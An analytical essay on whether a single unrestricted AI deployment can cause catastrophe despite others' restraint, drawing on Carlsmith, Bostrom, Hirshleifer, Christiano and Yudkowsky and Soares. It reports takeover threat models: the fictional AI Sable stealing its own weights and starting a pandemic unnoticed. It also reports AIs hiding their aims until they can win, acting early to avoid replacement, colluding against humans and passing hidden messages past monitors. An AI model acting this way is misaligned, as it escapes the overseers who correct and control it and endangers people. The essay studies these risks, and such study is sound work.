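# Whether a single unrestricted AI deployment is enough for catastrophe when other developers hold back

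## What the claim says and what would make it true

A recurring question in AI safety research is how much restraint helps when not every developer practises it. Suppose twenty developers can each build a dangerous system. Nineteen hold back by leaving out certain abilities, adding safeguards, or refusing to connect the system to anything important. The twentieth runs an equally powerful system with no limits.

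If nineteen developers limit their AI systems and a twentieth does not, the weakest-link view is that the nineteen have achieved very little, because a single system without limits is enough for catastrophe whatever the others do. On the containment view, the nineteen still have capable AI of their own and the support of governments and large companies, and can detect, contain or outcompete the twentieth system before it causes a catastrophe.

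Restraint means a developer's choice to limit an AI system's capabilities, its use without safeguards, or the settings in which it runs. An unrestricted deployment is a capable system running without such limits. It can be a public product, a system that a company runs on its own servers for its own staff, or an open-weight model that a private person runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and then remove its safeguards. An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its operators intend and misaligned when it does not. The twentieth system could be dangerous either way, since an aligned system may competently help an operator who wants to kill people.

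Catastrophe means human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The theft of a customer database falls far short of that, but it may still be evidence about whether AI attackers or AI defenders tend to win. This is usually called the offense-defense balance, which compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it.

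### Limits bind only those who accept them

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divides the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or hacking (65 percent).
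2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
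6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable, and in May 2022 raised the total to more than 10 percent.

Developers' restraint bears on the third premise. In practice, it is enough that a system never seeks power in the situations it actually meets, even if it would behave badly in others. Limiting its capabilities helps, because people can predict and correct a weaker system more easily. A weaker system also has more reason to cooperate, since it would probably lose a contest with humans. Carlsmith's example is a system that excels at one kind of scientific research but is poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. It could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. Developers can also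 limit a system's surroundings, much as an employer can hire a contractor without giving them access to the company's bank account. Running the system on a computer without internet access, for example, rules out certain kinds of hacking.

Carlsmith sees scaling as the problem, because developers have strong incentives to make the most advanced systems more capable, and a safety method that works only below some level of capability stops working once someone exceeds it. A limit also covers only the system to which a developer applies it. As more actors become able to build such systems, the odds rise that one of them is overconfident, unusually tolerant of risk, or out of reach of the regulators who restrain the rest. If spending on safety leaves less money for capability, the least careful developers may even end up with the strongest systems, although Carlsmith notes that more responsible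 developers tend to have more resources and talent. Carlsmith also considers "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of a test environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it.

Carlsmith's fifth premise follows from the fourth only if what he calls correction fails, meaning that people do not notice what the system is doing and stop it. Whether they succeed depends equally on how capable the system is and how strong its opponents are, and by then those opponents will have AI tools of their own. Carlsmith does not think it "at all a foregone conclusion" that damage in the trillions grows into the disempowerment of everyone. Anyone who holds the strict weakest-link view would have to put the fifth premise close to 100 percent. Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise covers the combined effect of all misaligned systems in a world where correction has already failed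 on a very large scale, so it is not an estimate for one rogue developer among nineteen careful ones.

### Weakest link, sum and best shot

Economists have terms for this disagreement. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it, and economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is only the smallest individual contribution, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success benefits everyone.

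The economist Hal Varian illustrates all three in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with the defense of a city. If the wall's strength depends on its builders' total labor, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, the enemy comes over at the lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

On the weakest-link view, safety from AI depends on the least careful developer, so the precautions of nineteen developers cannot make up for the twentieth's lack of them. On the containment view, safety depends on either the combined effort of all defenders or the effort of the best one. If efforts add up, every developer who watches for misuse and every company that secures its computers makes the whole harder to attack, and the twentieth developer merely fails to add a share. If one excellent defender is enough, a single laboratory can protect everyone by finding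 a vulnerability (a flaw in software that an attacker can use) and publishing the patch (the change that removes it). Real defenses mix these types, as Varian says of systems generally. One laboratory can write a patch for the whole world, but each organisation has to install it, and an attacker may need only one that did not.

Whether another developer raises or lowers the risk depends on how developers' efforts combine. Varian shows that when agents differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding agents makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on whoever makes the least effort. A twenty-first AI developer might therefore strengthen the defence in the first case or leave a gap in it in the second.

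It also changes who is tempted to shirk. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on anyone else, and Hirshleifer found that people then come closer to providing enough. Under the best-shot rule they fall further short, because each can wait for another to do the work. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested both predictions in experiments and strongly confirmed them. This is a problem for the containment view, because if one strong defender can protect everyone, each restrained developer has a reason to leave the defense to another.

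Hirshleifer's best-known illustration is an island called Anarchia, where every inhabitant builds the dyke along their own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest. Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, pointed out that a worried islander can also build a dyke across the interior, enclosing their own land. This protects them even if the neighbor neglects the coast, and it doesn't require the neighbor's consent. On a square island with two owners, the islander builds three lengths of dyke instead of two, where a length is one side of the island. The arrangement takes five lengths in total, compared with the four that the pair would need if they cooperated.

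That inner dyke is a small example of containment, which requires that the harm cross a boundary somebody can guard. A hospital, for example, can disconnect its network from the internet. There are fewer such boundaries against an airborne disease, and fewer still against a system that has already copied itself onto the machines they were meant to protect.

### Why one of the twenty is likely to go ahead

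*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that all twenty developers will hold back, even if none of them is malicious. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

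In their model, each agent estimates an action's value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. A harmful action therefore happens if the highest estimate in the group is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the size of the group. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, any single agent has a 16 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one agent does so is about half with four agents and 97 percent with twenty.

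The result assumes agents who take their own estimates at face value. Bostrom and his co-authors show that an agent who knows about the curse can correct for it by acting only when the case for acting looks stronger, and the more agents there are, the stronger it must look. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the curse is not a flaw inherent in agents. That is right, but all twenty developers would have to make the correction, and the overconfident ones are the least likely to. Groups can also agree to hold back, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines.

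AI developers have motives beyond the common good, and most of these make the problem worse. The training programme AI Safety Fundamentals lists several in an introduction to AI governance. The first to deploy may take most of the gains. A deployer gets all the benefits of its own system but bears only a small part of the added risk. A developer who expects a careless rival to deploy can also argue that it should go first because its own system would be less dangerous. The number of developers also tends to grow. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers at Huawei released a model of comparable size, and roughly half a year later about six developers had such models.

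### The arithmetic

Let *n* be the number of developers, *p* the chance that any one of them deploys without limits during some period, and *q* the chance that defense then fails. A given developer causes a catastrophe with probability *pq*. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse with *q* added. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that the outcome is settled once anyone acts, whereas *q* allows for the possibility that others undo it. With twenty developers and *p* at 5 percent, there would be an average of one unrestricted deployment per period. Nobody has measured *p*, so the figures below only illustrate how the quantities interact.

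| Chance that defense fails (*q*) | Risk over one period | Risk over ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

The strict weakest-link claim is that *q* equals 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for instance, hold that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Even then, restraint reduces the risk before anyone has deployed. If one of the twenty developers cuts its own chance of deploying from 5 percent to zero, the risk falls from 64 to 62 percent. Under the strict claim, the others' restraint no longer helps once somebody has deployed. A defender who lowers *q* from 1 to 0.1 reduces the risk far more, from 64 percent to about 10. But as the last column shows, if every new generation of models gives each developer another opportunity to deploy, a defense that fails one time in ten mostly just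 delays catastrophe.

The formula assumes that developers' decisions are independent of one another, and that the outcomes of defense are too, but in practice neither is. Developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so they may make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either all twenty deploy or none does, and the chance that anyone deploys is 5 percent instead of 64. Defenses also share weaknesses. If developers decide independently but a defense with *q* of 0.1 would stop either every unrestricted system or none, the risk over one period is 6.4 percent, somewhat below the figure in the table.

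Competing developers may not choose their restrictions independently. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology that all of them will use against each other. A looser version is stronger in the contest, and the probability of a catastrophe that hits everyone depends only on the loosest choice. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without becoming any safer. Polborn proves that in any stable outcome where players do not randomise, all of them are equally loose, and that the most reckless player's preferences alone determine which levels are stable. In such an outcome, one developer cannot be unrestricted while the others hold back.

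Two details of the model count against the simple formula. First, recklessness is worst with two rivals and declines as more join, because a small loosening then does less to change who wins, so *p* may fall as *n* rises. Second, the players have no means of defense. Polborn assumes the weakest-link view, in that strictness has no benefit because a strict player cannot stop a catastrophe that a loose one has set off. If restrained developers could lower *q*, they would have less to lose by staying restrained.

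### What could lower *q*

Varian ends with a small model of attack and defense that helps in thinking about *q*. The chance that a system fails depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep the attacker from returning. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender must spend everything available. For AI, the model implies that cheaper attacks alone don't decide the outcome, since AI may lower the cost of defense to the same degree. Carlsmith similarly says that an AI's hacking skill matters only relative to the defenses of its time. But the attacker's motivation also affects the ratio, so a sufficiently determined attacker can outlast a defender whose costs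 are lower.

Restrained actors could lower *q* by detecting an unrestricted system in time to act, by containing what it can reach, or by outcompeting it. If these methods worked independently, each could fail 46 percent of the time and *q* would still be 0.1. But they are far from independent, mainly because the other two depend partly on detection.

Large undertakings are hard to hide. Carlsmith points out that developing and manufacturing technology can require conspicuous infrastructure, and that many institutions will be watching the places where power can be gained. But a misaligned system with long-term aims has reason to behave well for as long as openly pursuing them would risk correction, possibly until long after deployment. A human operator with a destructive plan has the same reason to keep it quiet.

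Containment gets harder the longer detection takes. Carlsmith contrasts shutting down a system that a laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet with removing one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. Defenders can also do some containment in advance, before there is anything to detect. How much they can do depends on the head start, the time between a restrained developer reaching a capability and an unrestricted actor having it. A developer whose model finds vulnerabilities a year before anyone else's can spend the year patching them. With a head start of a few weeks, much of the world's software would still be open to attack.

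If restrained actors hold most of the computing power, money and capable AI, they may be able to outcompete an unrestricted system and keep it from gaining ground, even if they never switch it off. This fails if the unrestricted system has a decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition combined. Short of such a lead, the outcome depends largely on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any plan a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with aligned AI have an equally good one. Carlsmith notes that if making AI safe also makes it slower or weaker, people who use aligned systems for defense start at a disadvantage, which reduces the protection that even a nineteen-to-one majority provides. Holding most of the resources also helps most against an opponent who needs to gain influence. Someone who only wants to release a pathogen doesn't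 need to take influence from anybody, and a larger share of the economy protects the majority only as far as they have spent it on defenses against disease.

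## A superintelligence built by anyone

The best-known defense of the weakest-link view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The book is about superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at almost every kind of mental task. Kraus (2025), in the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their central claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like current ones, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

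The argument has four steps:

1. Present methods do not yield an aligned superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
3. It acts before people notice what it is doing, or before they can stop it.
4. Therefore it does not matter who builds it, or how many others refrain.

The claim about alignment rests on how developers train AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such training to produce goals that merely resemble the intended ones. Evolution, for example, selected humans for survival and reproduction, but humans ended up craving ice cream. A model trained to be helpful may likewise end up with a strange goal that gives it no reason to keep humans alive. Developers also get only one try, because if the first system able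 to kill everyone does so, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over humanity, and compares a war against one to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so the system might think thousands of times faster than people. It could also copy itself in minutes and use science that humans have not discovered. Three chapters follow a fictional AI, Sable, that steals a copy of itself from its developer and runs it where nobody is watching. Sable gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself further, and invents microscopic factories that reproduce. Intelligence agencies notice its hacking but blame human criminals, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague.

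If all this is right, the nineteen careful developers cannot help much. They will face the twentieth developer's superintelligence with weaker tools unless they build their own, and those will be misaligned as well. The containment view therefore needs an AI strong enough to help stop a superintelligence but weak enough for people to control. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". They want governments to halt its development everywhere.

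### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described the general problem, of which AI is one possible case, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set one off by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep this secret for long, because others would discover it independently, and warning colleagues would spread the knowledge. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass and batteries. Before long somebody would destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

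Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

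Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with unusual motives, because mass destruction has become easy |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, because they gain by attacking first |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many actors with ordinary motives, each doing slight damage |
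| 0 | Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter) | Well-meaning actors who overlook a hidden risk |

One actor is enough in only some of these cases. With easy nukes, civilization falls because hundreds of people would each destroy a city. A single person would struggle to carry bombs to that many. A single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen could kill billions, and Bostrom would expect civilization to fall within a few years even if making the pathogen took five semi-skilled people a year. No single emitter matters to global warming, and if nineteen of twenty equal emitters stopped, emissions would fall by 95 percent.

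Yudkowsky and Soares describe developers who do not want to attack anyone. Their situation is closer to Bostrom's variation on the first nuclear test than to a "safe first strike", though he names AI as a possible source of one. In that variation, physicists find a 1 percent chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might go ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would not wait. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. An employee who believes that some other company would destroy the world anyway sees little reason to quit a well-paid job. Yudkowsky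 and Soares think this reasoning explains only part of the developers' behavior, and put more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risk.

Bostrom expects little from partial restraint. He writes that one actor's caution does "basically nothing" against easy nukes and may not help much against a safe first strike. Even halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would use a technology of mass destruction, would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. The reduction is so small because nobody knows in advance whether it would take one user or thousands to devastate civilization, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, would use the technology, then on his assumption the chance that 8,000 are enough is proportional to the logarithm of 8,000, so reducing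 the group to 4,000 lowers the risk by about 8 percent. Restraint helps more in the early years, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use the technology and employers can screen them.

A world with easy nukes stays vulnerable only until somebody finds an affordable protection, so Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

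### Obedient AI in too many hands

The alignment researcher Seth Herd reaches a similar conclusion while assuming what Yudkowsky and Soares deny, that developers can learn to make a self-improving AI that reliably follows its owner's orders. The first owner could use it to stop anyone else from building one, but Herd thinks this probably won't happen. If progress is fairly gradual, the first such AI will not have miraculous weapons. Its owner would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the whole world, which many people would not dare to do because it would risk nuclear war.

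So more and more people come to own such systems, until one owner orders an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI might build factories that reproduce themselves, underground or even away from Earth, and attack when it has a weapon that will work. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. All of them would be better off if nobody attacked, but each has reason to attack before somebody else does.

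The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and so far the world has survived. If each owner of a self-improving AI had a 1 percent chance per year of ordering a takeover that succeeds, the total risk per year would be about 9 percent with nine owners and 63 percent with a hundred. These invented numbers illustrate why Herd thinks the world might survive a handful of owners for a while, but not indefinitely.

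There is a tension in the argument. If whoever strikes first wins even against many rivals with AI of their own, the first owner, who has no such rivals yet, should find it even easier to prevent the technology from spreading. If the first owner can't do that, it is unclear why a later attacker would succeed. Herd answers that a first strike may be possible but so bloody that a decent owner would put it off, while a ruthless one would not. This explains why the first owner might hesitate, but not why the other owners would fail to prepare in the meantime. Herd also mentions that a loose coalition of AI systems could watch the world for dangerous projects, so his conclusion depends on hidden factories escaping the coalition's notice.

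### What each argument assumes about attack and defense

All three arguments favor the attacker, but for different reasons.

| Argument | Growth in capability | Secrecy | Physical steps | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Fast enough to leave human defenses behind | The system hides its aims until it can win | Several, all of which it completes before anyone stops it | No rival of similar strength takes humanity's side |
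| Bostrom's easy nukes | None needed, but protection arrives too late | Preparations too small for the police to notice | Very few, using common materials | A rival with the same weapon cannot protect a city |
| Herd | Gradual in public, then rapid in hiding | The buildup stays hidden for as long as it takes | Many, including mines and factories | Many, but a surprise attack defeats them all |

An attacker would need the least if nuclear weapons were easy to make, since the attack would require neither superior intelligence nor a long period of secrecy. A superintelligence would have to do much more to cause a catastrophe, and its opponents may have capable AI too.

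The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein offer a way to work out when the first system wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs that seek power, one of which starts later than the other. Let *A* be the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack, *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defense, and *L* the second one's lag. The attack succeeds if it comes before the defense is complete, which means

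*A* < *L* + *D*

If an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 10, a defender that lags by 15 days is ready on day 25 and survives. With a lag of 25 days, it is ready on day 35, which is too late. The time each system needs to become capable of attack or defense does not affect the outcome, as long as it is the same for both.

In one example, someone expects the second AI to lag the first by months, but expects attacks and defenses to take only days. In the model, the chance that one AI defeats the other is then at least 92 percent. This figure depends on those expectations being accurate. The model also favors the attacker by making the simplifying assumptions that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that an attack on an unprepared rival always works.

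It still helps test the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares. We can't infer the lag, *L*, from the fact that a system is superintelligent and misaligned. If capabilities grow gradually and several developers are close to the frontier, the lag is short, and the first system wins only if attacking takes about as long as defending, or less. The argument for a decisive advantage therefore needs a further premise about either the lead or the offense-defense balance. If a restrained developer gets there first, with a head start of *H*, the unrestricted system wins only if *A* + *H* < *D*. For example, a defense that takes 90 days would hold against a 30-day attack if the head start were longer than 60 days. But this assumes that the restrained developer's system is on its owner's side, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

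### How sudden the danger would be

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025), thinks the missing premise is a sudden jump in capability. She says the authors assume a single superintelligent AI that other systems cannot monitor or counter. She says they also assume a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human level to far above it, but they give the idea two sentences in the introduction and don't really defend it. Most people working on the problem expect more continuous progress, which would mean that studying today's systems teaches something useful about later ones.

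Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to the review, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording, about an uncontrolled explosion of self-improvement. She still held that the story requires a radical break between the first dangerous system and those before it. A reader of *The Problem*, MIRI's own short statement of the case, made much the same complaint. Collier seems to be right on the narrower question of whether one deployment is enough. Without such a break, the first system able to threaten everyone would appear among others nearly as capable, and its makers would have seen milder failures in earlier models.

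Kraus also doubts the physical steps, because microscopic factories might be very hard to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would simulate much of the work, extract more from existing data than people do, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. That would shorten *A*, though nobody can say by how much. People could have stopped Sable at each obstacle in its story. The developer could have guarded the model better, biology laboratories could have checked their customers, and cheap language models could have read everything Sable wrote. If a plan has six steps and each works 80 percent of the time, the whole plan works 26 percent of the time. A clever attacker does better, because it can choose its route and try again after a failure it hides.

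A misaligned system may also act without waiting to grow stronger. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a system that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success now to no chance later. It might also be overconfident, or want much less than the whole world. The first attempts could then come from systems no stronger than humanity, which would give people a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from warnings because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own.

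In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, by the time its training ends. Kraus found it implausible that a company would release such a system with no real safety testing into a world without meaningful AI regulation. Proving theorems is also a different skill from running a secret laboratory, so a system that good at mathematics would not necessarily have a decisive advantage.

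Gradual growth may not save humanity in the long run. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes a smooth takeoff and AI that is moderately likely to be somewhat kind, yet guesses that most biological humans will die or die out within 10 to 80 years. But if humanity declines over decades among many AI systems, no single unrestricted deployment caused the decline, and what the other nineteen developers do matters again.

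*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that critics need several hopeful assumptions to hold together and can hardly be more than 90 percent sure of all of them, so racing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent risk of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance, and that he had not been criticizing that claim. Both points are fair. A 10 percent risk would be reason enough for alarm, but it would also mean that stopping, containing or aligning the system usually works, which is closer to the containment view.

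### Would rival systems protect anyone?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "a hard call" whether one AI will dominate or several of similar ability will coexist. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the second possibility as a fairly stable mixture of competition and cooperation among many AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose even then, because the rival systems would also be misaligned and could cooperate against humanity.

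They suggest several ways AIs might come to trust each other. One system could inspect another's mind for dishonest intentions, or redesign itself so that others can see it is trustworthy. Two systems could jointly build a third that represents the interests of both. People could not join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. An AI that robbed humans would not necessarily lose the trust of other AIs, just as someone who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief.

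In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could set the systems against each other by rewarding any AI that reports a plot, but only until the systems could take the rewards for themselves. They compare this to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children, who pay informers from a treasure chest. The misaligned systems would have the most reason to conspire just before humans finished an aligned superintelligence, because they would be about to lose their last chance at power. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that current models can pass each other hidden messages, even when they were trained separately. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also argues that systems with different goals would probably side with one another.

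The treasure chest comparison allows for a period in which rewards work. While the systems cannot yet take what they want by force, each can gain by informing on the others, so any that plot together have to worry about betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a monitor must be clever enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but not so clever that it becomes dangerous itself. Whether such a monitor exists probably depends on how suddenly capabilities grow. If they grow in small steps, last year's trusted model may still understand most of what this year's model is doing.

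Collusion also requires that nearly every strong system be misaligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If a single system takes over, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems coexist, about a tenth of them will speak up for humans and may be able to bargain as part of a coalition, though a long war among AIs could still kill human bystanders. But having many systems doesn't protect humans if all developers use the same flawed method and fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect claim this about present methods. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than that, and need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion among what could be billions of AI agents. The next case considers how an aligned majority with 99 percent of the resources would fare against a misaligned minority.

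*The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes a superintelligence that a restrained developer might build as a defender. Suppose ordinary methods produce an AI about as clever and decent as a capable person. Developers can test it safely, because one copy at normal speed cannot take over the world. They then run billions of copies at a hundred times human speed, keep each copy's life short, and have newer copies watch the older ones. Together the copies would count as a superintelligence by the book's definition, and they would probably not kill everyone. One commenter found this pedantic, like answering a warning about nuclear war by noting that the missiles could all land in the ocean. Others doubted that the copies would stay decent, since language models left to talk among themselves for long periods already drift into very odd behavior. The post also concedes that competition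 would push developers toward more unified and more dangerous designs. The example still shows that a superintelligence could consist of many copies of a tested AI, rather than one alien mind that nobody was able to test.

### Careless developers

In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that reckless developers can still be competent enough to build a dangerous AI, because cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies remain giants in highly competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the more careful AI companies are reckless too, citing changes that Anthropic made to its voluntary commitments when it could not meet them. They also think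 no team could build a superintelligence safely with anything like modern methods, so a more competent developer would only reach disaster sooner.

Volkswagen and Boeing show that a careless company can stay near the top of its industry. But both were already large when they cut corners, and regulators eventually caught them, Volkswagen after years of illegal emissions and Boeing after two crashes. A careless AI developer can be dangerous without leading the field, but if it comes second, its system has to defeat whatever defenses the leader has prepared. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that the careless developer overtakes anyone, because they think the leader's own superintelligence would already have killed everyone.

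## Outcompeting a misaligned AI with 99 percent of the resources

Yudkowsky and Soares expect every superintelligence to be misaligned. But if developers can build aligned AI, and most of them do, the restrained majority will have help from systems as capable as the one they oppose. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a case where misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control the other 99 percent. He thinks humans could then hope to keep about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

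Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the misaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the hundred contestants should expect to end up with about a hundredth of the total, so humans together should expect about 99 percent.

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, each group has a plan as good as the AI's, which makes the contestants equal. Christiano means plans for gaining "flexible" influence, which people can decide later how to use, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money is the simplest case. If a misaligned AI could make a fortune by trading shares, an aligned AI could make the same trades and pay the profits into a different account.

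The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory argument that in some games the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could have used it instead. The name is misleading here, since nobody has to watch the misaligned AI and imitate it. Christiano's argument requires only that an equally good plan exists and that aligned AI can find it by the same kind of search.

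Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wondered in a comment how aligned AI would come to hold 99 percent of the resources. If nobody has solved alignment, he would expect misaligned systems to get most of them. But the 99 to 1 split could arise if developers had mostly solved alignment and a few misaligned systems appeared by accident or because malicious people built them. That situation resembles one in which nineteen developers are careful and a twentieth sets no limits.

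### Shares that add up to one

Christiano takes the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and then receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so players can compete for the prize but cannot change its size. Taylor also assumes that the game is symmetric, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. The shares may depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance.

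Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With a hundred players, one of them misaligned, *k* is 100. Each of the other 99 picks its action at random with the same probabilities as the misaligned player. By symmetry, each of the hundred players expects 1 percent of the prize, so the coalition expects 99 percent. If nineteen developers face an equally strong twentieth, *k* is 20 and the nineteen can secure 95 percent in expectation.

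These shares are expected values, so if a single winner takes everything, the misaligned AI could still have a 1 percent chance of winning under Taylor's theorem. In the earlier arithmetic, that would be a *q* of 0.01, and every new contest would add to the risk. If influence is divided more smoothly, as wealth often is, the majority loses about 1 percent of the future and there is no catastrophe.

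Smaller majorities can end up with less than their proportional share. Suppose five players each put a dollar in a pot and choose red or blue, and those who chose the less common color share the pot. Two partners who always choose different colors will take at least half the money, whatever the other three do. The three cannot copy this strategy exactly because pairing them off leaves one player over. For a majority of around 99 percent, this kind of leftover reduces its share by at most about a hundredth of a percentage point.

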